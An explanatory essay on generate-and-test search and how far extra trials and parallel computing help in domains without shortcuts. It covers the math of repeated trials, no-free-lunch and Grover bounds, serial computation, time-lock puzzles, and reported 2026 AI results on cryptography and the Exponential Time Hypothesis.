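# Search by trial and AI capability in domains without shortcuts

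## What search by trial is, and what it means to lack a shortcut

Search by trial means solving a problem by generating candidate solutions, testing them, and keeping whatever passes or scores best. Computer scientists also call it "generate and test". People resort to it when they can recognise a solution but don't know how to construct one. How much searching they need depends on what they already know.

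A combination lock with four dials of ten digits each has 10,000 settings. Someone without the code can only try settings, and learns nothing from a wrong one except that it is wrong. Finding the code therefore takes about 5,000 tries on average.

Douglas and Kirkwood (1989), in *Design Education in Chemical Engineering*, estimate that a chemical plant has something like 10,000 to a billion possible flowsheets (diagrams of the process units and the connections between them), with 10,000 to 20,000 equations behind each. Yet some companies expect an experienced engineer to produce a first design within two days to a week after a chemist discovers a new reaction. The engineer does this with rules of thumb, one of which is to recover more than 99% of every valuable material. Douglas and Kirkwood explain this rule using a column that washes a valuable gas out of a stream. A taller column costs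 more but loses less gas, and doubling or halving any one of the costs leaves the best recovery between 99.2% and 99.8%. So the engineer can rule out every design that loses much more than 1% without calculating any of them.

A shortcut is a method like this one, which reaches a solution with far fewer trials than testing candidates one by one. Shortcuts exist for the plant but not for the lock. Domains without shortcuts are classes of problem where no shortcut exists or nobody knows one. AI systems can generate and test very large numbers of candidates, many at the same time, but people disagree about how much this helps in such domains. Some expect a lead that no rival could close, while others expect steep diminishing returns.

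A small version of the dispute appears in the comments on *10 quick takes about agi*, a LessWrong forum post. One commenter proposed combinatorial explosion, the way the number of candidates multiplies with every added part, as a soft limit on intelligence, which would "eventually boil down to searching the best answer by trying". The reply was that engines and computer processors should face the same explosion, yet humans design them, while evolution never produced them in billions of years of trial and error. The commenter seems to have had something like the lock in mind, and the person replying something like the plant, so their claims don't really contradict each other.

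### The loop and its arithmetic

In every search by trial, a proposer generates a candidate solution and a checker tests it. If the candidate fails, the proposer generates another. If it passes, the search either ends or continues, to look for one that scores higher. The proposer can be a random number generator, a language model or a person. A checker is exact if it never makes a mistake and fallible otherwise.

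*Now It Can Be Told* (Aaronson, 2026) describes a case from November 2026. Charles Hoskinson, who knew of an unpublished paper by the AI company Anthropic, posted a cryptographic hash of its title. A hash is a scrambled string that anyone can compute from a text but nobody knows how to reverse, so Hoskinson could keep the title secret and later prove that he had known it. Michael DeBono then recovered the title with Gemini and Fable, AI models from Google and Anthropic, "basically just by guessing every plausible thing it could be". The models proposed titles and the hash function checked them, which takes very little computation and is exact for all practical purposes. The title has 126 characters, and even with only lower-case letters and spaces there are about 10^180 strings of that length, too many for any computer to try. Knowing how cryptographers title their papers, and roughly what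 this one was about, cut the list to a length that DeBono could manage.

When trials are independent, so that the result of one has no bearing on the next, the arithmetic is short. Suppose each trial succeeds with probability p. One trial fails with probability 1 − p, all N of them fail with probability (1 − p)^N, and at least one succeeds with probability

1 − (1 − p)^N.

The search takes E trials on average to succeed. The first trial always counts as one, and with probability 1 − p it fails and leaves the search where it started, so E = 1 + (1 − p)E, which gives E = 1/p. If p is one in a million, the search takes a million trials on average.

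| Trials | Chance of success, p = 1 in 1,000,000 | Chance of success, p = 1 in 100,000 |
|---|---|---|
| 1,000 | 0.1% | 1.0% |
| 1,000,000 | 63.2% | 99.995% |
| 10,000,000 | 99.995% | practically 100% |

If each trial has a one-in-a-million chance (p) of solving a problem, the chance of at least one success is about 0.1% after a thousand trials, 63% after a million, and over 99.99% after ten million. While the number of trials (N) is far below 1/p, doubling it nearly doubles the chance of success. Once N is several times 1/p, more trials add very little on that problem.

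In the right-hand column, the proposer is ten times as good, so a million trials are as likely to succeed as ten million were before. For small p the formula is very nearly 1 − e^(−pN), so only the product of p and N matters, and raising p tenfold has the same effect as running ten times as many trials. But running ten times as many trials takes roughly ten times the computing every time, whereas knowledge can raise p by much larger factors. For the paper title, it raised p by well over a hundred orders of magnitude.

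Real searches don't always follow the formula. Someone who works through the lock's settings in order never repeats one and needs about 5,000 tries on average, while someone who picks settings at random and forgets them needs about 10,000. A language model that keeps producing the same wrong answer gains nothing from the repeats. The value of p also varies from problem to problem, so *More Bang for the Buck* (2026), an analysis of repeated attempts by language models, applies the formula to each problem separately before averaging.

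*Large Language Monkeys* (Brown, Juravsky and colleagues, 2024) shows how much that variation matters. It measured coverage, the share of problems solved by at least one of k attempts, on SWE-bench Lite, a set of real software issues. DeepSeek-V2-Coder-Instruct, a 2024 model, solved 15.9% of the issues with one attempt each and 56% with 250. If p had been 0.159 for every issue, twenty attempts would have solved about 97% of them. So p must have been tiny for many issues, perhaps zero for some, and the average was a poor guide to how many attempts those would take.

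Search by trial assumes that somebody can tell when a candidate is right. *Inference-Time Amplification of Weak Reasoning Models* (2026) treats proposing a good candidate and recognising it as separate resources. The proposer supplies the chance that a good candidate turns up, and recognising it takes further information. *Sample, Mix, or Verify?* (2026) sets out how, with a fallible checker, success levels off at the checker's precision (the share of accepted candidates that are correct), however many candidates there are.

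### Four situations that people call "no shortcut"

The problem may have no structure to exploit. The lock is the example, provided it is well made. If it is worn, and each dial clicks at its correct digit, a thief can set the dials one at a time and needs at most 40 tries where there were 10,000 settings. With twelve dials the clicks cut a trillion settings to 120 tries. Without them, every wrong setting is like every other. For an idealised version of this search mathematicians have proved that no ordinary computer can do better than test the candidates, so here "no shortcut" is a theorem. More trials help just as the formula predicts, and they divide cleanly among machines as long as each has its own copy of the checker. (Anyone can copy a hash function a million times. A lock on a door is harder.)

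Even a theorem that a problem has no shortcut applies only to the problem as stated. *10 quick takes about agi* grants that some cryptography would probably hold against a superintelligence, but asks why this would matter if the superintelligence could take a wallet's owner and computer apart, atom by atom. The technology is hypothetical, but the argument is right that there can be an easier way to reach a goal than solving one particular problem.

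Much more often, a shortcut may exist but nobody has found it. Factoring large numbers is the standard example. Many online systems depend for their security on RSA keys, which are made by multiplying two large secret primes. Recovering the primes from the product is exceptionally hard, but no one has proved that it has to be. Newsroom America's *Rumors of AI Factoring Breakthrough Stir Encryption Fears* (2026) describes a known shortcut, Shor's algorithm, which factors in polynomial time (the number of steps grows only as a fixed power of the number's length) but needs a quantum computer that nobody has built. Methods for ordinary computers are already partial shortcuts. In September 2026, an Anthropic engineer used the company's model Claude to help factor a 270-digit number without a new algorithm. Testing possible divisors one by one could have meant trying numbers up to 135 digits long.

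Here, "no shortcut" means that people know of none on a given date. On 30 November 2026, Newsroom America had only rumours of a fast factoring method for ordinary computers. On 5 December, Anthropic and OpenAI (2026) announced that their researchers, while testing unreleased models, had separately found weaknesses in some of the cryptography that protects the internet. The weaknesses lie in the underlying mathematics and "have always existed". A forecast that assumes such a problem will always require brute-force trials can suddenly prove wrong.

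Some problems have steps that must be done one after another. *LCS35 Time-Lock Crypto Puzzle* (Rivest, 2019) describes one that Rivest set at MIT in 1999 and meant to take 35 years. Starting from 2, the solver repeatedly squares the current number and keeps the remainder after dividing by n, a large number that is the product of two secret primes. MIT CSAIL's *Programmers solve MIT's 20-year-old cryptographic puzzle* reports that this takes roughly 80 trillion squarings. Each squaring needs the result of the one before, so dividing the work among more computers doesn't make it faster.

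Computer scientists call the length of such a chain its serial depth, and here the only way to finish sooner is to make each step faster. Bernard Fabrot, a self-taught programmer from Belgium, took three years and three months using software. A team using reprogrammable chips took two months, so each of its squarings was about twenty times as fast. Rivest had a shortcut, because anyone who knows the two prime factors of n can shrink the exponent first and finish after a few thousand multiplications. Everyone else has to do all 80 trillion steps unless they can factor n.

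In *The Serial Scaling Hypothesis*, Liu, Preechakul and colleagues (2025) argue that many practical problems are inherently serial, including predicting where a crowd of colliding particles will be at a later time. They call a problem inherently serial if no parallel circuit of reasonable size can solve it in a number of layers that grows much more slowly than the problem. Their argument depends on the widely held but unproved belief that some problems with polynomial-time solutions are inherently serial. It also concerns the general case, and they grant that a parallel method may solve most instances that come up in practice, or give a good enough approximation. Enough processors can replace depth by trying all the possibilities at once, but the number needed grows exponentially. Liu and colleagues use a hard Sudoku as an example. A machine could skip the chain of reasoning by checking every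 way to fill in the blanks at once, but a puzzle with 50 blanks has about 5 × 10^47 of them.

In the last situation, the only test is a slow or noisy trial in the real world. To learn whether a new catalyst will survive a year in a plant that runs day and night, a company has to run it for a year. Testing a hundred catalysts side by side costs a hundred times as much and still takes a year. Results also vary between runs, and because random error shrinks with the square root of the number of runs, halving it takes four times as many.

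Calculation can replace some trials. Douglas and Kirkwood list a series of cost estimates for new plants, with errors falling from about 40% for the first rough design to about 3% for the contractor's figure. Engineers work through these estimates to avoid building expensive failures. Fewer than 1% of ideas for new designs ever reach commercial use. But calculation can't settle every question. One commenter under *10 quick takes about agi* pointed out that several hypotheses may fit all the existing data, and then only a better instrument can decide between them. In the same thread, someone replying to a comment about combinatorial explosion noted that machine learning already reduces the number of experiments in drug and materials research, and asked how low the number has to go. That depends a good deal on how long each experiment takes.

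### What more trials might bring

Suppose a group can run a thousand trials on a problem with p = one in a million. Its chance of success is 0.1%, so for practical purposes it can't solve the problem. With ten million trials it almost certainly can. Extra trials make this difference only within a range of difficulty. If p is one in 10^30, both numbers of trials will almost certainly fail, and each tenfold increase brings into reach only problems whose p is ten times smaller.

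A group that already runs a thousand trials a day will solve the one-in-a-million problem in about a thousand days without more machines. With a hundred times as many machines, it would reach the same answer in about ten days. Serial depth or a slow test limits how much time extra machines can save. If one trial takes a year, no number of machines can produce a result in less than a year.

Suppose two groups with equally good proposers and checkers are racing to find the same answer, and one runs trials ten times as fast. Each trial is equally likely to be the first success, so the larger group wins about ten races in eleven. The smaller group would also succeed eventually, but would take ten times as long on average. That delay matters little if the larger group needs a day, but it may be decisive if the larger group needs a year. The smaller group can close the gap entirely if its knowledge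 makes p, the chance that a trial succeeds, ten times higher. Once the winner publishes the answer, everyone else can confirm it with a single trial.

A lead of this kind is a decisive advantage only if it is so large and lasting that rivals with fewer trials cannot match the result in the time that matters. Some forecasts of AI capability depend on such leads, and neither of the other two gains implies one. Two competing laboratories found the cryptographic weaknesses of 2026 within months, but both have enormous computing power, so the case doesn't show how a rival with less computing power would fare. Rivest's puzzle is a slightly better test. Fabrot's opponents had chips that did each step about twenty times as fast, but he beat them by 25 days because he had started about three years earlier, and they would have won if they had started a month sooner.

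## What is proved about searching without structure

The combination lock is one of the few problems where mathematicians can prove how much searching a solution takes. In their idealised version, exactly one of M items is marked, and the searcher can only pick an item and test it. The searcher needs (M + 1)/2 tests on average, or about half of M, and greater intelligence cannot reduce that number.

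The proof is short. Until the marked item turns up, every test gives the same answer, "no". A plan can only react to answers that vary, so every plan, however ingenious, amounts to a list of items that the searcher could have written down beforehand. If the mark is equally likely to be on any item, it is equally likely to be first on the list, second, or anywhere down to last. The average number of tests is therefore

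(1 + 2 + … + M)/M = (M + 1)/2.

Testing an item twice wastes a test, and choosing the order at random doesn't change the average number of tests, because every order has the same average. Igel and Toussaint show in *Recent Results on No-Free-Lunch Theorems for Optimization* that when n of the M items are marked, finding one takes (M + 1)/(n + 1) tests on average. If 99 of the lock's settings open it, the average falls from 5,000 tries to about 100.

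Intelligence can still help a thief open a real lock, because the owner may have used a birthday. In that case some settings are more likely than others, and the thief has to know this from a source other than the failed tries.

Extra machines speed up the search in proportion to their number. If M items are split evenly among k machines, the average time falls from about M/2 rounds of testing to about M/(2k), while the total number of tests stays at about M/2.

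### A 128-bit key, and bitcoin mining

An encryption key of 128 random bits has 2^128 possible values, about 3.4 × 10^38, so finding it by exhaustive search takes about 1.7 × 10^38 tests on average. A billion machines that each test a billion keys a second make 10^18 tests a second. They would need about 1.7 × 10^20 seconds, or some 5 trillion years. (This treats the cipher as a sealed box that reveals nothing about a wrong key except that it is wrong, which people believe of good ciphers but haven't proved.)

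With a thousand times more machines, the search would still take 5 billion years. A thousand is about 2^10, so a thousandfold increase in machines lets the search handle keys ten bits longer in the same time. The first billion machines could find an 86-bit key in about 15 months on average, and a trillion could find a 96-bit key in that time. Whoever chooses the key can cancel this gain by adding ten bits, which takes almost no extra work.

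Bitcoin miners compete at this kind of search. A miner collects recent payments into a block, adds an arbitrary number and computes a hash of the result. The block counts only if the hash falls below a target, and the only known way to find such a hash is to keep changing the number and hashing again. Every hash has the same tiny chance of success whoever computes it, so a miner who does 1% of all the hashing finds about 1% of the blocks. The bitcoin software adjusts the target so that the whole network finds a block about every ten minutes, or 144 a day, of which the 1% miner averages one or two. A miner with a millionth of the hashing would wait 19 years on average. Past failures don't shorten the expected wait, because miners aren't working through a list that will run out.

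If all bitcoin miners buy ten times as many machines, the target becomes ten times harder to hit and everyone's income stays the same. Each miner earns in proportion to its share of the total hashing, so a miner with 51% of the hashing finds 51% of the blocks, which is only a small advantage over the rest. Bitcoin does have a threshold at one half, because its software accepts whichever version of the record has the most hashing behind it, so a majority miner can outpace everyone else combined and rewrite recent entries. That threshold comes from bitcoin's design, since the search itself doesn't give the larger party more than its share.

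### The no-free-lunch theorem

Most problems give more feedback than success or failure. An aircraft wing design, for example, has a measurable drag, and an engineer who finds a good design can look at similar ones next. Wolpert and Macready (1997) proved in *No Free Lunch Theorems for Optimization* that no search method uses such scores better than any other when performance is averaged over all possible problems.

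Their theorem concerns a finite set of candidates X and a finite set of possible scores Y. A problem is a function f that gives every candidate a score, so there are |Y|^|X| problems in all, where the bars mean "the number of elements in". A search method picks a candidate, sees its score, and uses all the scores so far to choose the next, never picking the same candidate twice. Let s(f, m, a) be the sequence of scores that method a has seen on problem f after m picks, and let c be any measure of performance that depends only on this sequence, such as the best score in it. Then for any two methods a and b, any m, any measure c and any value v,

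the number of problems f with c(s(f, m, a)) = v equals the number with c(s(f, m, b)) = v.

A case with four candidates, each scoring 0 or 1, shows why. There are 16 possible problems, one for each way of assigning the scores. Whichever candidate a method tries first scores 1 in eight of them. If it scores 1, each of the other three candidates scores 1 in exactly four of the eight problems that remain possible, so the first score gives no reason to prefer one of them to another. The same is true at every later step. Averaged over all problems, a method that always moves towards better scores therefore does no better than one that moves towards worse scores or one that picks at random.

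One objection to the theorem is that nobody faces all possible problems. In nearly all of them, a candidate's score has nothing to do with its neighbours' scores. Igel and Toussaint make this objection precise, starting from a sharper form of the theorem that covers any set of equally likely problems. All methods perform equally on such a set if and only if it is "closed under permutation", which means that shuffling any problem's scores among the candidates always gives another problem in the set. Search for one marked item has this property, since moving the mark to another item gives a problem of the same kind. This also shows why the bound of (M + 1)/2 holds for every searcher.

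Few sets of problems are closed under permutation. With four candidates and two scores, only 31 of the 65,535 non-empty sets are closed. With eight candidates, 511 of about 10^77 are. These counts don't settle much, because people don't choose their problems at random, and Igel and Toussaint themselves ask whether the rare closed sets might be the ones that matter. Their better argument assumes that neighbouring candidates never differ in score by the full range from worst to best. Shuffling the scores would sometimes put the best candidate beside the worst, so the set of problems that meet this assumption isn't closed, and some methods must do better on it than others. The chemical plant in the previous section meets the assumption, because a slightly taller column has a slightly different cost.

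Wolpert and Macready had an answer ready for this. Structure helps only a searcher who knows what it is and whose method makes use of it. They prove a second version of the theorem, in which the average runs over all the ways that problems could be distributed instead of over the problems themselves, and again no method comes out ahead. What decides performance is the fit between a method and the problems it meets. In symbols, if P(f) is the probability of meeting problem f, the probability that method a gets a given result after m tests is

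P(result) = Σ P(result | f, m, a) × P(f), summed over all f.

The first factor depends only on the method, and the second depends only on the world. *What is important about the No Free Lunch theorems?* (Wolpert, 2020) uses the example of the travelling salesman problem (finding the shortest round trip through a set of cities). Thousands of person-years of research have presumably produced methods that fit the kinds of map researchers care about.

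A searcher could try to learn which methods fit which problems by checking what did well on earlier ones. This works in practice, but Wolpert points out that it too rests on an assumption about the world, because choosing the method that did worst on test data is just as good when averaged over all problems. He grants that it is hard to imagine a scientist doing so.

The theorem therefore doesn't limit how well AI can do on the problems people actually meet. A model trained on many solved problems may fit new ones very well, and the theorem rules out only a model that fits every possible problem. It also covers only methods that test complete candidates. Wolpert and Macready exclude branch and bound, which rules out whole groups of candidates by judging incomplete solutions. The thief with the clicking dials does much the same when he tests one dial without touching the rest.

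### Quantum search

The bound of M/2 doesn't apply to quantum computers, because they can test all the candidates at once. Lov Grover found the method in 1996. The computer holds all M candidates at the same time, each with an amplitude, a number whose square gives the probability that a measurement will produce that candidate. All the amplitudes start at 1/√M. Each round begins with one test, which flips the sign of the marked candidate's amplitude. The computer then reflects every amplitude about the average, so that one below the average ends up the same distance above it.

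With four candidates, every amplitude starts at 1/2. The test changes the marked amplitude to −1/2, which lowers the average to 1/4. Reflection about this average takes the three unmarked amplitudes from 1/2 to 0 and the marked one from −1/2 to 1. A single test therefore finds the item with certainty, while ordinary search would take 2.5 tests on average. When the number of candidates M is large, each round adds about 2/√M to the marked amplitude at first, and the whole search takes about (π/4)√M rounds, or 785 for a million candidates. The search has to stop at the right moment, because further rounds reduce the probability of finding the item.

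A quantum computer would need about 1.4 × 10^19 rounds to find a 128-bit key, far fewer than 1.7 × 10^38. But the rounds have to run one after another, so at a billion rounds a second the search would take about 460 years. Doubling the key length to 256 bits roughly restores the original difficulty.

Bennett, Bernstein and colleagues (1996), in *Strengths and Weaknesses of Quantum Computing*, proved that no quantum method can improve on the square root by more than a constant factor. Zalka (1997), in *Grover's quantum searching algorithm is optimal*, ruled out even a constant-factor improvement by showing that for any number of tests up to about (π/4)√M, no method has a higher chance of success than Grover's.

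The proof compares the state of the computer when item y is marked with its state when nothing is marked. The two states start out identical and must end up far apart for the computer to identify y. Each test can increase the distance between them by at most twice the computer's current amplitude on y. But the squares of the amplitudes add up to 1, so the computer can't have a large amplitude on every item at once. Adding the squared distances over all M possible positions of the mark gives at most 4T² after T tests, while identifying the item with certainty requires a total of about 2M, so T must be at least √(M/2), or 0.71√M. Grover's method uses 0.785√M tests, and Zalka raised the lower bound to match it with a finer version of the same argument.

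Running machines in parallel speeds up quantum search much less than ordinary search. With k quantum computers testing at the same time, the limit of 4T² rises to 4kT², so T can fall by at most a factor of √k. Giving each computer its own share of the items achieves that. A hundred quantum computers would cut the 460 years to 46, while a hundred ordinary machines would cut an ordinary search to a hundredth of its time. Getting the quantum search down to one year would take more than 200,000 machines. The total number of tests also rises by a factor of √k, while in ordinary search it stays the same. *Asymptotic bounds on quantum partial search algorithm and its applications* (2026) describes a parallel scheme that does slightly better than a standard one, but the improvement is in lower-order terms, which matter less as the list grows. A rich competitor therefore has a smaller lead over a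 poor one in quantum search than in ordinary search, at least when both have the same kind of machine.

### Work that has to wait

Ordinary search for a marked item is unusual in that all of it can run in parallel. Most tasks include some work that has to wait for other work. Amdahl's law, which the computer designer Gene Amdahl put forward in 1967, gives the consequence. If a share s of the work is serial and the rest divides perfectly among k machines, the job runs faster by a factor of

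1/(s + (1 − s)/k),

which never exceeds 1/s.

| Machines | 50% serial | 5% serial | 1% serial | 0.1% serial |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 1.8 | 6.9 | 9.2 | 9.9 |
| 100 | 2.0 | 16.8 | 50.3 | 91 |
| 1,000 | 2.0 | 19.6 | 91 | 500 |
| 1,000,000 | 2.0 | 20.0 | 100 | 999 |

If 5% of a job is serial, a hundred machines make it about 17 times faster, and a million make it only about 20 times faster. This limit, known as Amdahl's law, applies to any job that mixes waiting with parallel work, including AI research.

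The computer scientist John Gustafson objected in 1988 that people with more machines usually run a bigger job rather than the same job faster. If a day-long run spends 5% of its time on serial work and the other 95% using a thousand machines at once, one machine would need about 950 days to do the same work. Search by trial often fits Gustafson's description, since a thousand times more machines can examine a thousand times more candidates in the same time. Amdahl's limit matters for how soon one particular result can arrive.

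Rivest, Shamir and Wagner (1996), in *Time-lock puzzles and timed-release Crypto*, set out to construct a task in which almost none of the work can be done in parallel. They wanted to encrypt a message so that nobody could read it before a chosen time, for example to keep a diary locked for fifty years. They reject the idea of using a key short enough to find by exhaustive search. A computer that tests S keys a second would take T seconds on average to find the right one among 2ST possible keys, but N computers would finish N times sooner, and even a single computer might find it in the first minute.

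Repeated squaring, the basis of the MIT puzzle described in the previous section, avoids both problems. A toy version starts from 2 and squares ten times, keeping only the remainder after division by 77. The results are 4, 16, 25, 9, 4, 16, 25, 9, 4, 16, so the answer is 16. Ten squarings raise 2 to the power 1,024. Someone who knows that 77 is 7 × 11 can calculate (7 − 1) × (11 − 1) = 60 and replace the exponent with its remainder after division by 60. That remainder is 4, and 2^4 is 16. For a modulus of several hundred digits, finding the number that corresponds to 60 is provably as hard as factoring the modulus.

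Rivest and his co-authors write that squaring "seems" intrinsically sequential and that they know of no obvious way to parallelise it to any large degree, but they don't prove that it has to be done step by step. Their puzzle therefore has no known shortcut, whereas a theorem rules one out for the search for a marked item.

Its history also shows that the number of steps in a computation is a poor guide to how long it will take. In *Comments and observations about timelocks and verifiable delay functions*, Rivest recalls estimating 3,000 squarings a second in 1999, a rate at which the 80 trillion squarings would have taken more than 800 years. He assumed that computers would become 13 times faster by 2012 and another five times faster after that, or 65 times in all. Bernard Fabrot's ordinary desktop processor averaged about 780,000 squarings a second, 260 times the 1999 figure, and the rival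 team's reprogrammable chips averaged about 15 million. As Rivest told MIT CSAIL, nobody had found a way to avoid doing the 80 trillion squarings, but each one had become much faster than he predicted.

The 1996 paper mentions that a small amount of parallel work may be possible inside each squaring. It also argues that a large budget would buy only a modest lead, because the fastest single computer an intelligence agency can get is only a small factor faster than what a consumer can buy. The factor of 20 between Fabrot's computer and his rivals' chips is bigger than "small" suggests, but a second chip would not have increased it, whereas every extra chip speeds up a search for a key. MIT CSAIL's *Time-Lock Crypto Puzzle, and Time Capsule of Innovations* announces a successor puzzle, which Rivest expects to take at least 15 years.

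### Problems that resist parallel machines

Complexity theorists study the same question for whole classes of problems. They call a problem parallel if it can be solved by a circuit whose width grows no faster than a fixed power of the input size N, and whose depth (the number of layers signals pass through in turn) grows no faster than a fixed power of log N. For an input of a million bits, the logarithm to base 2 is about 20, so a depth of log N is about 20 layers and a depth of (log N)² is about 400, while a depth of N is a million.

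The standard example of a problem that seems to have no such circuit is the circuit value problem, which is to compute the output bit of a given diagram of logic gates from its input bits. Working through the gates in order is easy, but each gate may depend on the results of earlier ones, and nobody knows a general way to skip ahead. The problem is P-complete, meaning every problem solvable in polynomial time can be efficiently translated into it. A fast parallel method for it would therefore give fast parallel methods for all of those problems, which most researchers think is unlikely.

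Even if they are right, P-completeness doesn't imply that every step must wait for the one before it. A method that solved an N-step problem in √N rounds would count as slow in this theory, because √N grows much faster than any power of log N, but it would reduce a trillion steps to a million rounds. So a forecaster can't use a proof of P-completeness to determine how much time parallel machines would save on a particular job.

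Wolfram (1985), in *Undecidability and Intractability in Theoretical Physics*, made a broader claim about nature. Theorists usually look for formulas that give the outcome of a process without following each step. But some physical systems can act as general-purpose computers. Predicting such a system also requires a computer, and no computer can in general get ahead of another by more than a limited factor. *A New Kind of Science* calls a system computationally irreducible when predicting its behaviour requires almost as many steps of computation as the system itself performs.

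His examples are cellular automata, rows of black and white cells that all change together by a fixed rule. Rule 128 is easy to predict. A cell is black at the next step only if it and both its neighbours are black now, so after 100 steps it is black only if it and the 100 cells on either side were all black at the start. Mathematicians have proved that Rule 110 can carry out any computation, though it looks no more complicated than Rule 128. Under Rule 110, a cell turns white if it and both neighbours are black, or if it and its right-hand neighbour are both white, and otherwise it turns black.

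The word "almost" in Wolfram's definition matters because one can save steps in any automaton by tabulating what every possible stretch of cells becomes after several steps. For ten steps at a time the table needs 2^30 entries, about a billion, and for twenty steps it needs about 10^18. Making the table means doing the trials in advance, and the table's size grows exponentially with the number of steps saved. On his book's website, Wolfram Science, Wolfram also grants that one can jump ahead a limited distance in Rule 110 where the pattern is sparse. In 1985 he presented his larger claim, that irreducible systems are common in physics, as a thesis. For most of his examples, his only evidence was that no shortcut had been found.

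Israeli and Goldenfeld, in *On computational irreducibility and the predictability of complex physical systems*, reply that people seldom need every detail. They grouped cells into blocks, discarded some of the information in each block, and looked for a simpler automaton that correctly predicts what was left. This worked for 240 of the 256 simplest automata. In Rule 146, which produces seemingly random patterns, they took blocks of three cells and recorded only whether all three were black. The blocks then follow Rule 128 exactly, with one step for every three of the original. To predict whether a block will be all black in 300 steps, it is enough to check whether that block and the 100 blocks on either side are all black now.

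The figure of 240 is less impressive than it sounds, because it counts every automaton that could be simplified at all, and in many cases the simpler version is just as hard to predict as the original. Nobody has proved that Rule 146 is irreducible, and the prediction for it isn't very informative, since the answer from a random start will almost always be "no". Rule 110 was the only one of the 256 with a proof of irreducibility, and the paper's result for it, which the paper itself calls trivial, is that one pattern of five cells can't appear after the first step. The paper does establish that an irreducible system may have predictable features, but Wolfram had already written in 1985 that some questions with easier answers might remain. Neither side has shown how often those are the questions that people care about.

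Liu and colleagues mention a cleaner example from number theory. Computers can quickly decide whether a number is prime, but finding its factors remains hard. Someone who only needs to know whether the number is prime doesn't have to search for its factors.

### Serial depth in AI models

Liu and colleagues apply this to machine learning, where most progress has come from chips that do many things at once. They hypothesize that progress on many important problems requires more steps in sequence, not just more parallel computation.

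Part of the argument is a theorem about transformers, the design behind most language models. A transformer sends its whole input through a fixed number of layers, so one pass is a computation of constant depth, however wide the layers are. If the usual assumptions of complexity theory hold, a single pass can't solve an inherently serial problem in general. This limit doesn't apply when the model writes out its reasoning, because each word it produces becomes input for the next pass. A model with 100 layers that writes 10,000 words can build a chain of up to a million layers. The hypothesis therefore doesn't prevent today's reasoning models, which work this way, from solving serial problems, but it implies that they can't replace all of those sequential steps with more processors.

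Diffusion models start from random noise and clean it up over many rounds, but Liu and colleagues prove that these rounds don't add serial computing power. If one pass of the underlying network has constant depth, the whole model can solve only problems that a constant-depth circuit could solve, even with infinitely many rounds. They connect this with the observation that extra rounds soon stop helping. In one experiment they cite, a diffusion model for text did about as well with 32 rounds as with 1,024. The theorem assumes a well-trained network and an answer whose complexity doesn't grow with the problem, so it may not apply to other designs.

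The argument's other claim, that real tasks are serial in the required sense, is less secure. Liu and colleagues note that a grade-school word problem resembles the circuit value problem, since each sum uses the results of earlier ones. But P-completeness describes how difficulty grows as problems get longer without limit, and a word problem with six steps is short enough for almost any method.

They also cite experiments that fit the hypothesis. Aggarwal and Welleck (2025) had a model use the same total number of words on either one longer chain of reasoning or several shorter ones followed by a majority vote, and the longer chains did better on four sets of mathematics problems. In a simulated humanoid control task, a network with eight narrow layers beat one with four layers that were 16 times as wide. However, a majority vote is a weak form of search by trial. If most attempts share a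 mistake, the mistaken answer wins the vote, whereas an exact checker would pick out a single correct attempt among thousands of wrong ones.

As with the hard Sudoku, parallel trials can replace a chain of reasoning, but the number of trials needed grows exponentially with the length of the chain. If every step has two plausible continuations and only one is right, a chain of 20 steps takes about a million trials on average, and a chain of 100 steps takes about 10^30. A better proposer that picks the right continuation 99% of the time completes 100 steps without a mistake in about 37% of trials, so it needs fewer than three on average.

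## Problems believed to have no shortcut, and the shortcuts found in 2026

Mathematicians can prove that a combination lock has no shortcut because a wrong setting reveals nothing about the right one. With most hard problems, the solver can read the whole problem, and a clever method may be able to use something in it. Nobody knows how to rule this out, so the absence of a shortcut for these problems is a conjecture.

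The standard example is satisfiability, or SAT, which asks whether some set of yes-or-no choices meets every condition on a list. Suppose a host is deciding whether to invite Ann, Bob and Carol. Ann or Bob must come. If Ann comes, Carol must come too. Bob and Carol can't both come, and Ann and Carol won't come together unless Bob does. If A means "Ann comes", and so on, the conditions are

(A or B) and (not A or C) and (not B or not C) and (not A or B or not C).

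There are 2^3 = 8 possible guest lists, and only the list with Bob alone works. With n guests there are 2^n lists, or about 1.3 × 10^30 for a hundred guests, but checking any one list is quick. When no condition mentions more than three variables, the problem is called 3-SAT.

NP is the class of problems for which a computer can check a proposed solution in polynomial time. P is the class of problems a computer can solve in polynomial time, and the P versus NP question is whether the two classes are the same. 3-SAT is NP-complete, meaning a computer can efficiently translate every problem in NP into it. A polynomial-time method for 3-SAT would therefore be a shortcut for scheduling, route planning and thousands of other problems. Most researchers believe no such method exists.

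In *The Moral Hazard of Avoiding Complexity Assumptions* (2016), a post on the blog Computational Complexity, the computer scientist Lance Fortnow wrote that researchers lack the tools to prove strong limits outright, so they show that one problem is hard by assuming that another is. He named the strong exponential-time hypothesis and the Unique Games Conjecture as assumptions that nobody could be fully sure of, but thought that computer scientists were unlikely to disprove them soon. In October 2026 AI models refuted the first and proved the second.

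### The Exponential Time Hypothesis

Exhaustive search isn't the fastest way to solve 3-SAT. Take the condition "Ann or Bob or Carol must come". The host can first suppose that Ann comes, then that Ann stays away and Bob comes, and finally that both stay away and Carol comes. These cases leave n − 1, n − 2 and n − 3 guests to decide about, so the time T(n) is roughly

T(n) = T(n − 1) + T(n − 2) + T(n − 3),

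which grows like 1.84^n instead of 2^n. A refinement from 1985, which Cook (2026) describes in *The Exponential Time Hypothesis is False*, takes about 1.618^n steps. For a hundred variables that is 8 × 10^20 steps. Later methods brought the base down to about 1.3.

In 1999 Russell Impagliazzo and Ramamohan Paturi proposed that the base of the exponential running time can't be brought arbitrarily close to 1. Their Exponential Time Hypothesis (ETH) states that for some c > 0, every algorithm for 3-SAT needs at least 2^(cn) steps on the hardest formulas with n variables. The strong version (SETH) concerns k-SAT, in which each condition may mention up to k variables. It states that for every ε > 0 there is some k for which no algorithm solves k-SAT in 2^((1 − ε)n) steps. If SETH is true, exhaustive search is close to the best possible method when the conditions are long enough.

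Anthropic counted more than 800 papers that assume ETH or something stronger, according to *Anthropic's AI-written ETH Proof Was Checked by Copies of the Same AI* (Novaknown, 2026). One result in these papers concerns finding k people who all know each other in a network of n. Testing every group of k takes about n^k steps, and if ETH were true, the exponent would have to grow in proportion to k for any method. Such theorems are still valid, but they no longer show that any problem is hard, because their assumption is false.

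### The refutation of October 2026

Models at OpenAI and Anthropic both found a faster algorithm on 16 October, and the companies announced their results ten days later. *A 2^o(n) Time Algorithm for 3-SAT* (Anthropic, 2026) reports that an internal research version of Claude found the core algorithm "with 14M output tokens and no human input". A token is a word or part of a word, and 14M tokens is about as much text as a hundred novels. Anthropic's researchers then worked with Claude to improve the presentation.

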